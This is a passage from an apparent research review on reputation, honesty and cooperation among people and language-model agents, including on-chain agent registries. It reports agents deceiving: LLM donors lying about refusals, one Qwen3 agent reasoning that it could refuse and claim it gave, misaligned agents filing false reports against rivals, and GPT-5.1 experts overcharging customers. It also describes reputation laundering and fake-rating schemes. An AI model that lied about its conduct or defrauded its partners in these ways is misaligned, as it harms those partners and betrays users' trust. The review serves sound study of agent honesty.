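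In Kamei and Nesterov's experiment, about 47% of participants with free, stored reports appeared to follow a rule of cooperating with partners whose record showed cooperation at least half the time and defecting against the others. People would do this if they were following a convention that rewards good records, or if they took a bad record as a sign that the partner would defect again. In the treatments where only the next opponent saw a report, participants who had just cooperated were indeed more likely to cooperate again.

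It is equally hard to tell why investors abandoned managers caught lying. Walking away lost the investors money on average, which looks like punishment. But most investors were unwilling to invest in a project with only one star, so a cautious investor who had concluded that the manager was dishonest might have walked away to protect themselves.

People's dispositions are also less stable than the types in the models. Without reports, nearly half of Kamei and Nesterov's participants seemed to always defect. When reporting was free, that share fell by more than a third if only the next opponent saw the report, and by about half if the record was permanent. Many apparent defectors were therefore responding to incentives, unlike the bad types in the models, who defect regardless.

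Unconditional honesty is just as difficult to identify. In the investment game, 17% of managers with random partners (seven people) never lied, compared with 3% of those with fixed partners (one person). Managers were randomly assigned to the two treatments, so a stable group of truth-tellers should have been about equally common in both, though these numbers are small. Tergiman and Villeval also measured participants' manipulativeness and their concern for the total payoff, but neither explained who lied.

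People would still care about their reputation if every record were removed. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and want others to see them as honest. People have this second motive even when others' beliefs about their character do not affect their future earnings. The motive evidently has limits, since among managers who had random partners and lied at least once, 83% told at least one lie that the cards could expose.

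An experiment could better isolate record-based reputation by separating records from the people who created them. Each participant could act once under a numbered name, then pass the name and its record to a randomly chosen successor and receive a share of the successor's earnings. Participants would have a reason to protect the record, as in Kreps's market for names, but the record would contain no evidence about the character of the person now using the name. If partners still rewarded good records and participants reported truthfully more often than they did without records, inference about persistent types could not explain the difference.

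## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of its situation and replies with an action. Experimenters can control such agents in ways they cannot control people. They can run every player on the same model with the same instructions, so that no player has a lasting character of its own, and can tell players exactly how much to value the future.

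### Gossip among nine agents

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) studied groups of nine agents playing a donation game. In each round, one agent can give up 1 point so that another gains 5. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, and no two meet twice, so a recipient can never give back to its donor. After the donor decides, the recipient posts a public message about what the donor did, in a tone anywhere from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent can read all earlier messages, and recipients are free to lie. The experimenters tell the agents that the game is endless but stop it after 36 rounds, when every pair has met once.

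Suppose agents give only to those whom nobody has reported for refusing. A donor then gives up 1 now to keep receiving 5 whenever it is later a recipient. Giving is worthwhile if 5δ ≥ 1, that is, if the discount factor δ is at least 0.2. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever gives.

### Incentive or habit

This threshold helps separate agents that respond to incentives from agents that cooperate regardless. The table shows how often donors gave in five versions of the game. In the last column, δ is 0.99 but the agents know which round is last. The theory then predicts that nobody ever gives, by the same backward reasoning as in the chain-store puzzle.

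| Model | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 1% | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 50% | 62% | 60% | 0% |
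| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 24% | 1% | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and OpenAI's o4-mini, which both reason at length before they answer, behave much as the theory predicts. They give when the future benefit of a good reputation outweighs what they lose by giving, and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o Mini gives nearly every time there is gossip, even when δ is 0.1 and each gift lowers its total payoff. Without gossip it gives only 36% of the time, so it responds to the presence of an audience but not to how much that audience can affect its future payoff. This looks more like a habit from training than a calculation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have absorbed human assumptions about reputation, punishment and politeness from their training text.

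The other models fit neither description well. Kimi-K2 gives about half the time when δ is 0.1, but never when the end is known. LLaMA 4 Maverick gives less when δ is 0.5 than when it is 0.1.

Even o4-mini follows incentives less closely in another setting. The same researchers built a market with six sellers and six buyers, using the customised-product game described earlier. When buyers could post reviews, DeepSeek Reasoner's sellers supplied high quality 99% of the time, up from 11% without reviews. o4-mini's sellers did so 83% of the time with reviews and 82% without.

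The instructions also limit what these results can show. They describe each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, with the sole goal of maximising its own discounted payoff, so the experiment tests whether a model can follow an incentive when told to pursue it. A business might give its agents quite different instructions. In the main runs, the instructions also include an explanation of how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Without that explanation, DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini gave every time, but LLaMA's rate of giving fell from 94% to 58% and Kimi-K2's from 73% to 46%.

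Cooperating out of habit is not necessarily worse than cooperating out of calculation. A model that cooperates whatever the incentives resembles the commitment types in theories of belief-based reputation. If a developer could train a model to be honest in the same way, strangers could trust its copies even if they met only once. However, outsiders cannot easily tell such a model from one that is honest only while incentives favor honesty.

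### What agents reported about themselves

In another version of the game, donors also publish their own reports of what they did, and they can lie. The table shows how often donors gave with and without these self-reports, how often the reports were true, and an estimate of how many refusals donors admitted.

| Model | Gave, without self-reports | Gave, with self-reports | True self-reports | Refusals confessed (estimate) |
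|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% | no refusals |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% | 50% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% | no estimate |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% | 36% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% | 0% |

The honesty rates are hard to interpret by themselves, because a donor that gave has no reason to deny it. To estimate how often agents told the truth when it was embarrassing, let C be the share of donors that gave and H the share of true reports. If donors that gave never misreport, the share of refusals confessed is

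(H − C)/(1 − C).

For Kimi-K2, the estimated share of refusals that agents reported truthfully is (0.49 − 0.22)/0.78, or about 35%. The assumption that agents reported every gift truthfully is not quite right, because GPT-4o Mini's agents gave slightly more often than they reported truthfully, so they must have misreported some gifts. If agents using other models did the same, they must have admitted more refusals than the table shows, so the estimates are minimums. The o4-mini estimate is based on very few refusals.

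Zhu and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning models maintain both high cooperation and high honesty. But DeepSeek Reasoner never refused to give, so its perfect score does not show whether it would have lied about a refusal. LLaMA's agents rarely gave and apparently hid every refusal. The models in between confessed to between a third and two-thirds of their refusals.

Reputation still helped with the best models by removing the conduct that an agent might want to lie about. It cannot do the same for fresh private information, because an agent can choose whether to give but not whether its task is urgent. Even a well-behaved agent will regularly have a routine task and a reason to call it urgent.

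The recipient also publishes a message, so it can contradict an agent that lies about its past conduct. One Qwen3 agent expected this in its written reasoning, but argued that readers would not know whom to believe in the first round, so it refused to give and claimed that it had. None of the Qwen3 agents ever gave, so they all earned nothing, while DeepSeek Reasoner's agents averaged a discounted total of 15.4 points.

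Once nobody gives, an agent receives nothing whether it lies or confesses. Qwen3's 36% confession rate is therefore a poor measure of how it would behave if lies could succeed.

Cooperation collapsed in three of the eight models when agents could self-report, while the other five still gave at least 71% of the time. LLaMA's fall from 94% to 15% is far too large to be chance, but the figures for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 varied a good deal between runs. The chance to deny a refusal may have made refusing look safer, although in theory everyone could have ignored the self-reports.

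### Why the messages worked

Record-based reputation depends on a shared understanding of what a record means. To test this, Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. When the instructions did not say what the digits meant, o4-mini's rate of giving fell from 98% to 20%. One of its agents reasoned that nothing linked a signal to any future reward. When the instructions said that 1 meant approval, the rate rose to 99%. The same instruction raised Kimi-K2's rate from 3% to 56%. In the main experiment, ordinary language seems to have provided the shared understanding, because the models had already learned what praise and criticism are for.

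Recipients had no material reason to be truthful or to lie, because in the equilibrium the researchers describe, a recipient's future income does not depend on what it posts. Most agents praised donors that gave, but a Gemini agent thanked a donor that had given it nothing, and a Qwen3 agent accused a generous donor of refusing to give.

Deliberate slander did limited damage. The researchers added two attackers that gave nothing, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they compared the messages with their own experience. This is encouraging, but posting was free and compulsory. Kamei and Nesterov's human participants became much less willing to report when reporting cost them even a small amount.

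### Whether cooperation needs gossip

Zhu and colleagues also prove that if agents see only their own meetings, the only equilibrium is for nobody to give, and they note that their reasoning models behaved this way. The proof appears to contradict the contagion results of Kandori and Ellison, which require agents to see no more than their own meetings.

The results differ because the proof assumes that other agents' strategies depend only on public information. An agent that receives nothing therefore cannot respond by refusing the next agent it meets, which is how contagion works. The proof also uses the rule that partners never meet again, but this rule alone would not protect a cheater, because refusals could still reach the cheater through third parties. The rule also cannot hold forever in a group of nine, which has only 36 possible pairs.

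Suppose instead that partners can meet again and both can give at each meeting. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma in which the gain from cheating, g, and the loss from being cheated, l, are both 1/4. In the earlier four-player calculation, the threat of contagion would deter a first refusal if δ were at least 0.38. A patient victim might still prefer not to retaliate, the problem Ellison's amnesties solve.

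The zeros in the table therefore do not show that cooperation without gossip is impossible in general. Never giving is an equilibrium, but many games of this kind have others. Language models could plausibly fail to find contagion on their own, since a whole group has to expect it before it can deter anyone.

### Copies that do not know it

Zhu and colleagues list their results by model, which implies that all nine agents in a run used the same one. They also set the models to choose the most likely words rather than vary their choices at random. The agents are therefore copies of one another, but the instructions for the donation game do not mention this. Each agent has its own name and record, and its goal is to maximise its own payoff. The experiment does not test the earlier example, in which one owner has 100 copies with a shared record.

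Using copies of the same model may make a group's behaviour more extreme. Qwen3's agents gave 69% of the time on average, but the spread between runs was so wide that some runs must have had almost full cooperation and at least one almost none. Similar agents pushing one another towards one of the two equilibria would produce such a spread, although small differences in early play can have the same effect among unrelated agents.

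*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tests whether agents play a public goods game differently when they know they are playing copies of themselves. In each of 20 rounds, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. With two players, each point contributed returns only 0.8 to its contributor, so a selfish player does best in a single round by contributing nothing. But if two copies always choose alike, the other copy matches each point, which raises the return to 1.6, and even a selfish player should contribute everything.

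GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3. In half of the games, each model was told only that it faced another AI agent. In the other half, it was falsely told that it faced itself. When both players were also told to maximise their own payoffs, GPT-4o contributed 3.0 points more on average if it was told that it faced itself, and Sonnet 4 contributed 3.3 more. When both players were told to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less if it was told that it faced itself.

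These effects were fragile. When Long and Teplica repeated the experiment with reworded instructions, no reminders of the opponent's name and no request for reasons, the increases for selfish players shrank to 0.1 and 0.5 points. Because they made all three changes at once, their results do not show which one mattered.

In the last experiment, four real copies of a model played together. Copies of Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions and copies of Qwen3 with selfish instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when they were told who their partners were. Copies of Llama 4 with selfish instructions contributed less when they were told. Five of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference. The models' stated reasons seldom mentioned that they were playing themselves, but sometimes mentioned that the other player could reason as they did.

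Knowledge of a shared identity can therefore change how a model behaves, but not in a consistent direction. The larger increases in contributions came from a false statement that the models had no way to check. If agents treat supposed copies better, "I am a copy of you" becomes another self-report that a stranger can gain by faking.

### Agents with different characters

Other experiments give agents lasting differences, so reputation can also work by revealing what an agent is like. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) created RepuNet, a system for 20 agents that run on GPT-4o mini. Some agents have instructions to care about the group and others to pursue their own gain. The agents write assessments of one another, attach scores from −1 to 1, pass on gossip, and choose which partners to keep.

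The researchers ran three scenarios five times each: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game. In the investment game, a trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds and can later break its word. The table gives the rate of cooperation in the final rounds.

| Scenario | Full system | No gossip | No reputations | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 93% | 90% | 46% | 9% |
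| Energy saving | 85% | 81% | 29% | 19% |
| Investment | 98% | 96% | 26% | 17% |

Reputation made a large difference, but gossip added little. Agents could choose their partners, so they could leave those that had treated them badly, an option that strangers who meet at random do not have. The gossip was also about 90% positive, whereas Kamei and Nesterov's cooperative participants were more willing to pay to report defectors than to report cooperators. Mostly positive gossip can help agents find good partners, but it gives them little warning about bad ones.

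The investment game comes closest to a test of honesty, because the trustee makes a promise. But the promise concerns something the partner will see, as do the firm's promises in Fudenberg and colleagues' model. GPT-4o Mini cooperated only 9% of the time in Ren and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma when there was no reputation or gossip, so its habit of cooperating depends heavily on the setting and on the character that the instructions give it.

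### Reports as weapons

Agents may have more reason to lie about others when they compete. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that market products on social media, rival chatbots, and fishing fleets that share a lake. In each simulation, they made half of the agents likely to break the rules, either by instructing them to be aggressive or by training them on unrelated bad behaviour, such as harmful advice and insecure code. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and they repeated every setting eight times.

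At first, any report removed the accused agent from the simulation. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had taught them to. Well-behaved agents were removed almost as quickly as rule-breakers. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders, probably because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for the others.

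Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory leaves this kind of malicious reporting largely unexplored. Ye and Steinhardt tried several remedies. If a small language model checks every report, false reporters still lose nothing and can try again. If the system also removes agents whose reports fail the check, it punishes honest mistakes as severely as deliberate lies. In the chatbot simulation with badly trained agents, that rule performed worse than removing agents at random.

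A better approach gives each reporter a reputation of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that passed a check and f is the number that failed. A new agent starts at 2/3. The system adds up the reputations of those who have reported an agent and checks the accusation when the total reaches 2/3. A new agent's report is enough to trigger a check, but a habitual liar's is not.

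An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones, a tactic the researchers call reputation laundering. If it files one true report for every two false ones, its reputation after 15 reports is 7/18, or 0.39, so two such agents can still trigger a check together. Their reputations never fall below 1/3, however long they continue.

Ye and Steinhardt solve this by making each false report count for more than the last. If the first counts as three failures, the second as six and the third as nine, the same agent's reputation falls to 0.04 after 15 reports. It would take 17 reporters with that reputation to trigger a check.

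The researchers score each method by how well it removes rule-breakers while sparing others, with random removal scoring 1. Among badly trained marketing agents, immediate removal scored 1.33, checking every report 1.89, simple reputation 2.30 and escalating penalties 2.76. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. In one of the fishing simulations, simple reputation did much better, scoring 7.65 compared with 4.47 for escalating penalties.

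Over a longer period, escalating penalties would bring back the problem of false alarms, though fifteen rounds are too few to show this. An honest agent that is wrong in 5% of its reports has a reputation of about 0.68 after 100 reports, but only 0.20 after 1,000. The simple formula would give it 0.95. Because even careful reporters accumulate mistakes, a permanent system would need to discard old ones or make the penalty depend on an agent's error rate.

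Reputation in this system also rests on verification. It decides which accusations deserve a check, but a separate judge decides whether they are true.

### Experts whose customers cannot check

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, study a setting closer to the problem of fresh private information. They simulated a market in which customers depend on experts, as patients depend on doctors. In each round, a customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts know which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and cures only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and cures both. A cure is worth 10 to the customer. The expert can give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, which amounts to a false claim about what it did.

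Customers can tell when the cheap treatment has failed to fix a big problem, but not when they have paid too much to fix a small one. The researchers simulated 15 markets in each condition. Each market had four experts and four customers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and lasted 16 rounds. In half of the conditions, customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds but knew only about their own dealings with them. The table shows how often experts gave the cheap treatment for a big problem. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter.

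| Experts | Not recognisable | Recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

A single sentence about the expert's goal affected the results far more than reputation did. When experts had no stated goal, being able to recognise them raised customers' combined earnings over the whole game from $103 to $184. When experts were self-interested, it lowered those earnings from $160 to $55. Customers would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market.

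The experts' fraud does not show that GPT-5.1 cannot protect a reputation, because the agents knew that the game would end after 16 rounds. The theory predicts that selfish experts will cheat throughout a game with a known end. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini also stopped giving when they knew which round of the donation game would be the last.

The customers chose mainly by price and kept returning to experts that had cheated them. A record of cheating does not deter experts if the customers who can see it do not act on it. Human investors in Tergiman and Villeval's experiment, by contrast, rarely invested in the period after they caught a manager lying.

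### The age of the models

Newer models have since replaced all the ones used in these experiments. GPT-4o Mini dates from 2024, and most of the others date from 2025, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, LLaMA 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 4 and the tested versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The newest is GPT-5.1, from November 2025. The exact rates of honesty and cooperation in these experiments are therefore unlikely to hold for current agents.

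The difference between incentive and habit may last longer. In the donation game, the two models that reasoned most consistently about future payoffs were the quickest to stop cooperating when it no longer benefited them. If later models follow their instructions and incentives more closely, a well-designed reputation system could become more effective. But those models might also be more willing to lie when nobody can check what they say, unless their training gives them a reason to be honest that does not depend on reputation.

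## Evidence from deployed agents, whose names can be discarded

In the laboratory, experimenters decide how long a player keeps its name, but the owner of a deployed AI agent can often drop a name with a bad record and register a new one at little cost. This identity reset weakens every punishment that relies on a record, and it also affects owners who never cheat.

### Who pays for free names

Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed the problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, when online forums and auctions were new. In their model, players meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1, so a player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 and leaves the victim with −1. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see the history of every name, but players can change names for free, and nobody can tell a returning cheater from a newcomer. All players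 have the same motives, so reputation in this model is record-based.

If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had just cheated. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer. Players could instead all stop cooperating for a while after any defection, but in a large population somebody's mistake would trigger this punishment almost every period.

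The arrangement that survives mistakes makes newcomers pay. Veterans cheat newcomers with probability d, and newcomers cooperate anyway. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 today. If it is still playing next period, it returns as a newcomer and expects to earn d(2 − α) less than it would have as a veteran. It may lose 2 to a veteran who cheats it, and it can no longer take an extra 1 from newcomers. Cheating therefore does not pay if

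(1 − α)(2 − α)d ≥ 1.

If players stay for ten periods on average, α is 0.1 and d must be at least 0.58. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. If they stay for only four periods, it falls to 0.86. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population with occasional mistakes, so distrust of newcomers, including honest ones, is unavoidable when players can change names freely.

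With self-reports, the simplest way to penalize newcomers is to ignore their reports. In the baseline model, a lie gains 2, trust is worth 1 per period and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If listeners ignore every new name for its first T periods, a liar who changes names after discovery loses only those T periods of trust. Honesty then requires 9q(1 − 0.9ᵀ) ≥ 2, where q is the detection probability.

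| Detection probability | Periods of distrust needed | Share of future value an honest newcomer loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 47% |
| 0.25 | 21 | 89% |

If q is below 0.22, no period of distrust is long enough. A waiting period is also easy to evade, because an owner can register spare names in advance and let them age. A community would have to count completed work instead, or make newcomers work for less.

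Charging for names has a different drawback, since it can exclude poor players. In Friedman and Resnick's example with α = 0.1, money matters 100 times less to rich players than to poor ones. It would take a fee of about 111 to deter the rich from cheating and starting again under a new name, but a poor player expects to earn at most about 10 in a lifetime and so would never join.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per market. An intermediary can certify the pseudonym without learning whose it is, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Players then distrust anyone who doesn't use a certified pseudonym, and cooperation becomes almost complete again. For AI agents, the limit of one pseudonym would have to apply to each owner. If it applied to each copy of an agent, an owner could start afresh by making another copy.

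### Why a good name can tempt its owner

An agent with an excellent record may also gain by throwing it away. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli treat reputation as capital that an agent can either keep for the income it brings or cash in. Reputation has a level F, which measures how good the agent's ratings are, and a maturity M, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both lie between 0 and 1, and together they determine how much business the agent attracts, v(F, M). The numerical examples use v = √(FM), so a perfect score based on very few ratings attracts little business.

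Each period, the agent can stay honest, earn a fee f on each unit of business, and spend c on the quality of its work to maintain its ratings. Or it can seize a share θ of the business, pay a cost R to restart, and begin again with a poor and thin record. It cheats if

θv − R + δV₀ > fv − c + δV₁,

where V₀ is the value of its future after a restart and V₁ is the value of continuing honestly.

A better reputation raises both sides of this comparison, because it gives the agent more future income to lose and more business to seize. Gatta and colleagues solve the model exactly for the limiting case in which reputations change only if the agent restarts. The agent then has no reason to spend on quality, and lasting honesty is worth fv/(1 − δ). Temptation grows with reputation if θ, the share the agent can seize once, is greater than f/(1 − δ), the value of all its fees.

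The table uses their illustrative values of θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and R = 0.05, with business of 0.01 after a restart.

| Case | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9, business 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| δ = 0.9, business 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| δ = 0.95, business 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| δ = 0.9, business 0.8, 10% stake | 0.46 | 0.44 |

When δ is 0.9, the lesser-known agent stays honest because of what it would lose by restarting, but the better-known one cheats. Cheating begins when business reaches about 0.45. When δ is 0.95, future fees are worth more than the agent could seize, so it stays honest at any level of business. This case favours honesty because a restarted agent never rebuilds its reputation. An agent that could rebuild quickly would have less to lose.

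Cheating is also more attractive if the agent can keep its old name and part of its record, because one bad rating may barely affect a long list of good ones. Gatta and colleagues find that forcing cheaters to start again generally leaves fewer situations in which they gain by cheating. An identity reset therefore helps a cheater only if the old record would have been worse than none.

### Deposits that a cheater forfeits

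The last row of the table adds a stake, a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. The deposit is 10% of the business the agent handles, and locking it up costs 2% of the deposit per period. This deposit is enough to make the well-known agent honest, and locking it up costs about 3% of the agent's fee income.

An honest agent pays to keep its deposit locked up every period, while a cheater loses the deposit once. If δ were 0.99, a locking cost of 2% per period would outweigh the loss of the deposit for agents with a lot of business, and a larger deposit would make cheating relatively more attractive. In the limiting case, however, Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never turns an honest agent into a cheater, provided that locking up a unit of money costs less than the fee on a unit of business.

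In their model a cheater always forfeits its stake, but a lie about a private fact may never be discovered, so the stake has to be larger. If new names were free and carried no stigma, a lie that gains 2 and has a 10% chance of discovery would require a stake of 20. At 2% per period, locking it up would cost an honest agent 0.4 per period out of an average income of 1. As in the baseline, no stake would help if false alarms were as common as discoveries.

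Someone must also decide when an agent has cheated. Friedman and Resnick considered forfeitable bonds and noted that such bonds need a central authority, which many internet users would distrust.

### What agents declare about themselves

Data on names and ratings come from registries built to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard meant to help agents find and trust strangers. The registries are on blockchains, which are ledgers that anyone can read. An identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file describing the agent. The token is transferable, so the owner can sell the agent's name. A reputation registry lets anyone except the agent's owner or operators post a rating. A third registry would hold independent checks of agents' work, but *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) lists it as still in development.

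For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They counted 173,473 agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Only about 12,000 agents, or 7%, therefore had a valid file and a declared service. The paper's abstract calls these services live, but the analysis counts any valid file that lists a service, whether or not the service works.

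Most of the rest look like placeholders or mass-produced entries. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of all agents. Across the three blockchains, 50 descriptions account for 77% of the agents with a usable description. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) also finds few advertised services and highly concentrated ownership. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports many inactive "zombie" agents on Ethereum. But concentration doesn't always mean that one owner runs everything. One platform on Base registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

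Even the total number of registered identities is uncertain, and it is a poor guide to how many agents are at work. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains in August, but they found fewer on Ethereum and Base than Xiong and colleagues had in May. Lehmann's tracker shows 1,172,447.

A registration file is a self-report, and strangers could check parts of it.

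| Statement in the file | Possible check |
|---|---|
| A service is available at this address | Send it a request |
| The agent accepts automatic payments | Make a small payment |
| The agent can do a certain kind of task | Set a task with a known answer |
| The agent also has a name on another blockchain | Ask for a signature from the owner of that name |

The first two checks take little effort, and a false statement would usually fail them. Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is active, which discovery tools could use to hide placeholders. Jin and colleagues offer weaker evidence. They sampled 605 digital wallets linked to agents that advertised services through a common protocol for tools, and 445 had sent at least one transaction since January. A transaction shows that somebody was using the wallet, but not that the advertised service worked.

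A claim of skill is harder to verify because the owner can switch to a cheaper model after the test, and a file at an ordinary web address can change without leaving a trace on the blockchain. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) notes that the standard keeps service addresses and operating details in such files.

Most fresh private information never reaches the registry. An agent would tell its partner directly that it was busy or that its task was urgent. The registry logs ratings but not these claims, so a community could not use it to enforce a quota on them.

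### Ratings for a fraction of a cent

Ratings could still discipline agents if they described real dealings. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some of these ratings may have come from real customers who attached no evidence, but on Base only 6% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that the standard automatic-payment system uses.

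To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced who had first put money into each reviewer's wallet and flagged groups with a common source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

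The shares are estimates, because wallets funded from the same source may belong to unrelated people who withdrew money from the same exchange. Some cases leave little doubt, however. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave the top score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never acted again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents.

The flagged ratings did not always raise agents' scores. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged ratings may be automatic filler rather than attempts to promote particular agents.

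The fees in the last row are also the median cost of faking a good reputation, because one top rating would lift the median agent's average above 90. They are so low partly because most agents have very few ratings. If scores ran from 0 to 100, an agent with 100 ratings averaging 80 would need 100 more top scores to reach 90, which would cost about $0.27 on Base. But the registry accepts numbers far outside that range. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Using the median instead of the average, or limiting each reviewer's influence, would prevent this but wouldn't stop someone from submitting ratings from many wallets.

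The same fee can discourage honest customers from posting ratings. Jin and colleagues calculate that the average automatic payment on Base was only $0.055, so posting one rating costs about a twentieth of a typical purchase. A similarly small charge sharply reduced reporting in Kamei and Nesterov's experiment. The fee is less likely to deter owners who buy praise, because they benefit from the ratings.

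Praise that is easy to fake also makes names easier to replace. If fake ratings could immediately restore an agent's old standing, an agent that cheated in Gatta and colleagues' model would lose no future business. It would cheat whenever 0.64v, the difference between what it could seize and its honest fee, exceeded the cost of restarting. Buyers could stop agents from restoring their standing this way by ignoring unsupported ratings, but that would leave almost no ratings to use in the present data.

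An agent's record on one blockchain does not carry over to another either. Xiong and colleagues found no correlation between the scores of 159 agents on BNB Smart Chain and the same agents' scores on Base.

### Five thousand agents, one judge

Careful ratings on a common scale contain more information. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard and colleagues describe Cairn, a service that lets agents look up shared ratings before using a tool or dealing with another agent. To test the rating scale, they had a language model score about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

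About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 10% averaged below 0.35. These scores had almost no correlation with the agents' approval on the platform. A second model scored 3,306 of the comments, and its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the first model's. The two models may share some biases, but the scores are not random.

The judge's scores do not measure honesty, because the judge saw the comments but did not know whether the agents' claims about themselves were true. Agents in the lowest group still averaged 0.73 for good faith but only 0.23 for reasoning, and the judge mostly marked them down for low effort and self-promotion. The agents also did not rate one another, so the study provides no evidence on whether they would report truthfully.

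Chard and colleagues also simulated dishonest agents. Slander did little harm while honest raters were a clear majority, but the system failed abruptly as slanderers approached half of the population. If Xiong and colleagues' estimates are even roughly right, the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base are far beyond that point. When agents in the simulation dealt only with trusted partners, they stopped collecting evidence about liars and identified very few of them.

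Cairn halves the weight of old ratings every three days, which helps agents recover from mistakes but also lets cheaters recover without changing their names. By its formula, an agent with 20 fresh ratings of zero has a score of about 0.10. After twelve days without new ratings, its score rises to 0.44, so waiting helps it almost as much as taking a new name, which would give it the 0.50 of an unknown agent.

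### The missing comparison

These datasets cannot show how much more honest agents would be if their names were permanent. Every agent in the ERC-8004 registries can acquire a new name, so there is no comparison group that lacks this option. Owners who keep one name for months may also differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing the two could mislead. Evidence from older marketplaces is a poor substitute. Friedman and Resnick cite two early studies in which negative comments lowered prices for some goods on eBay, but those sellers were people, and they too could register again with a new email address.

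The ratings mostly concern service, so they cannot show whether agents report truthfully. Reviewers use the same field for response times, risk scores and revenue in dollars. A fast and reliable agent could score well while misstating its costs to every customer.

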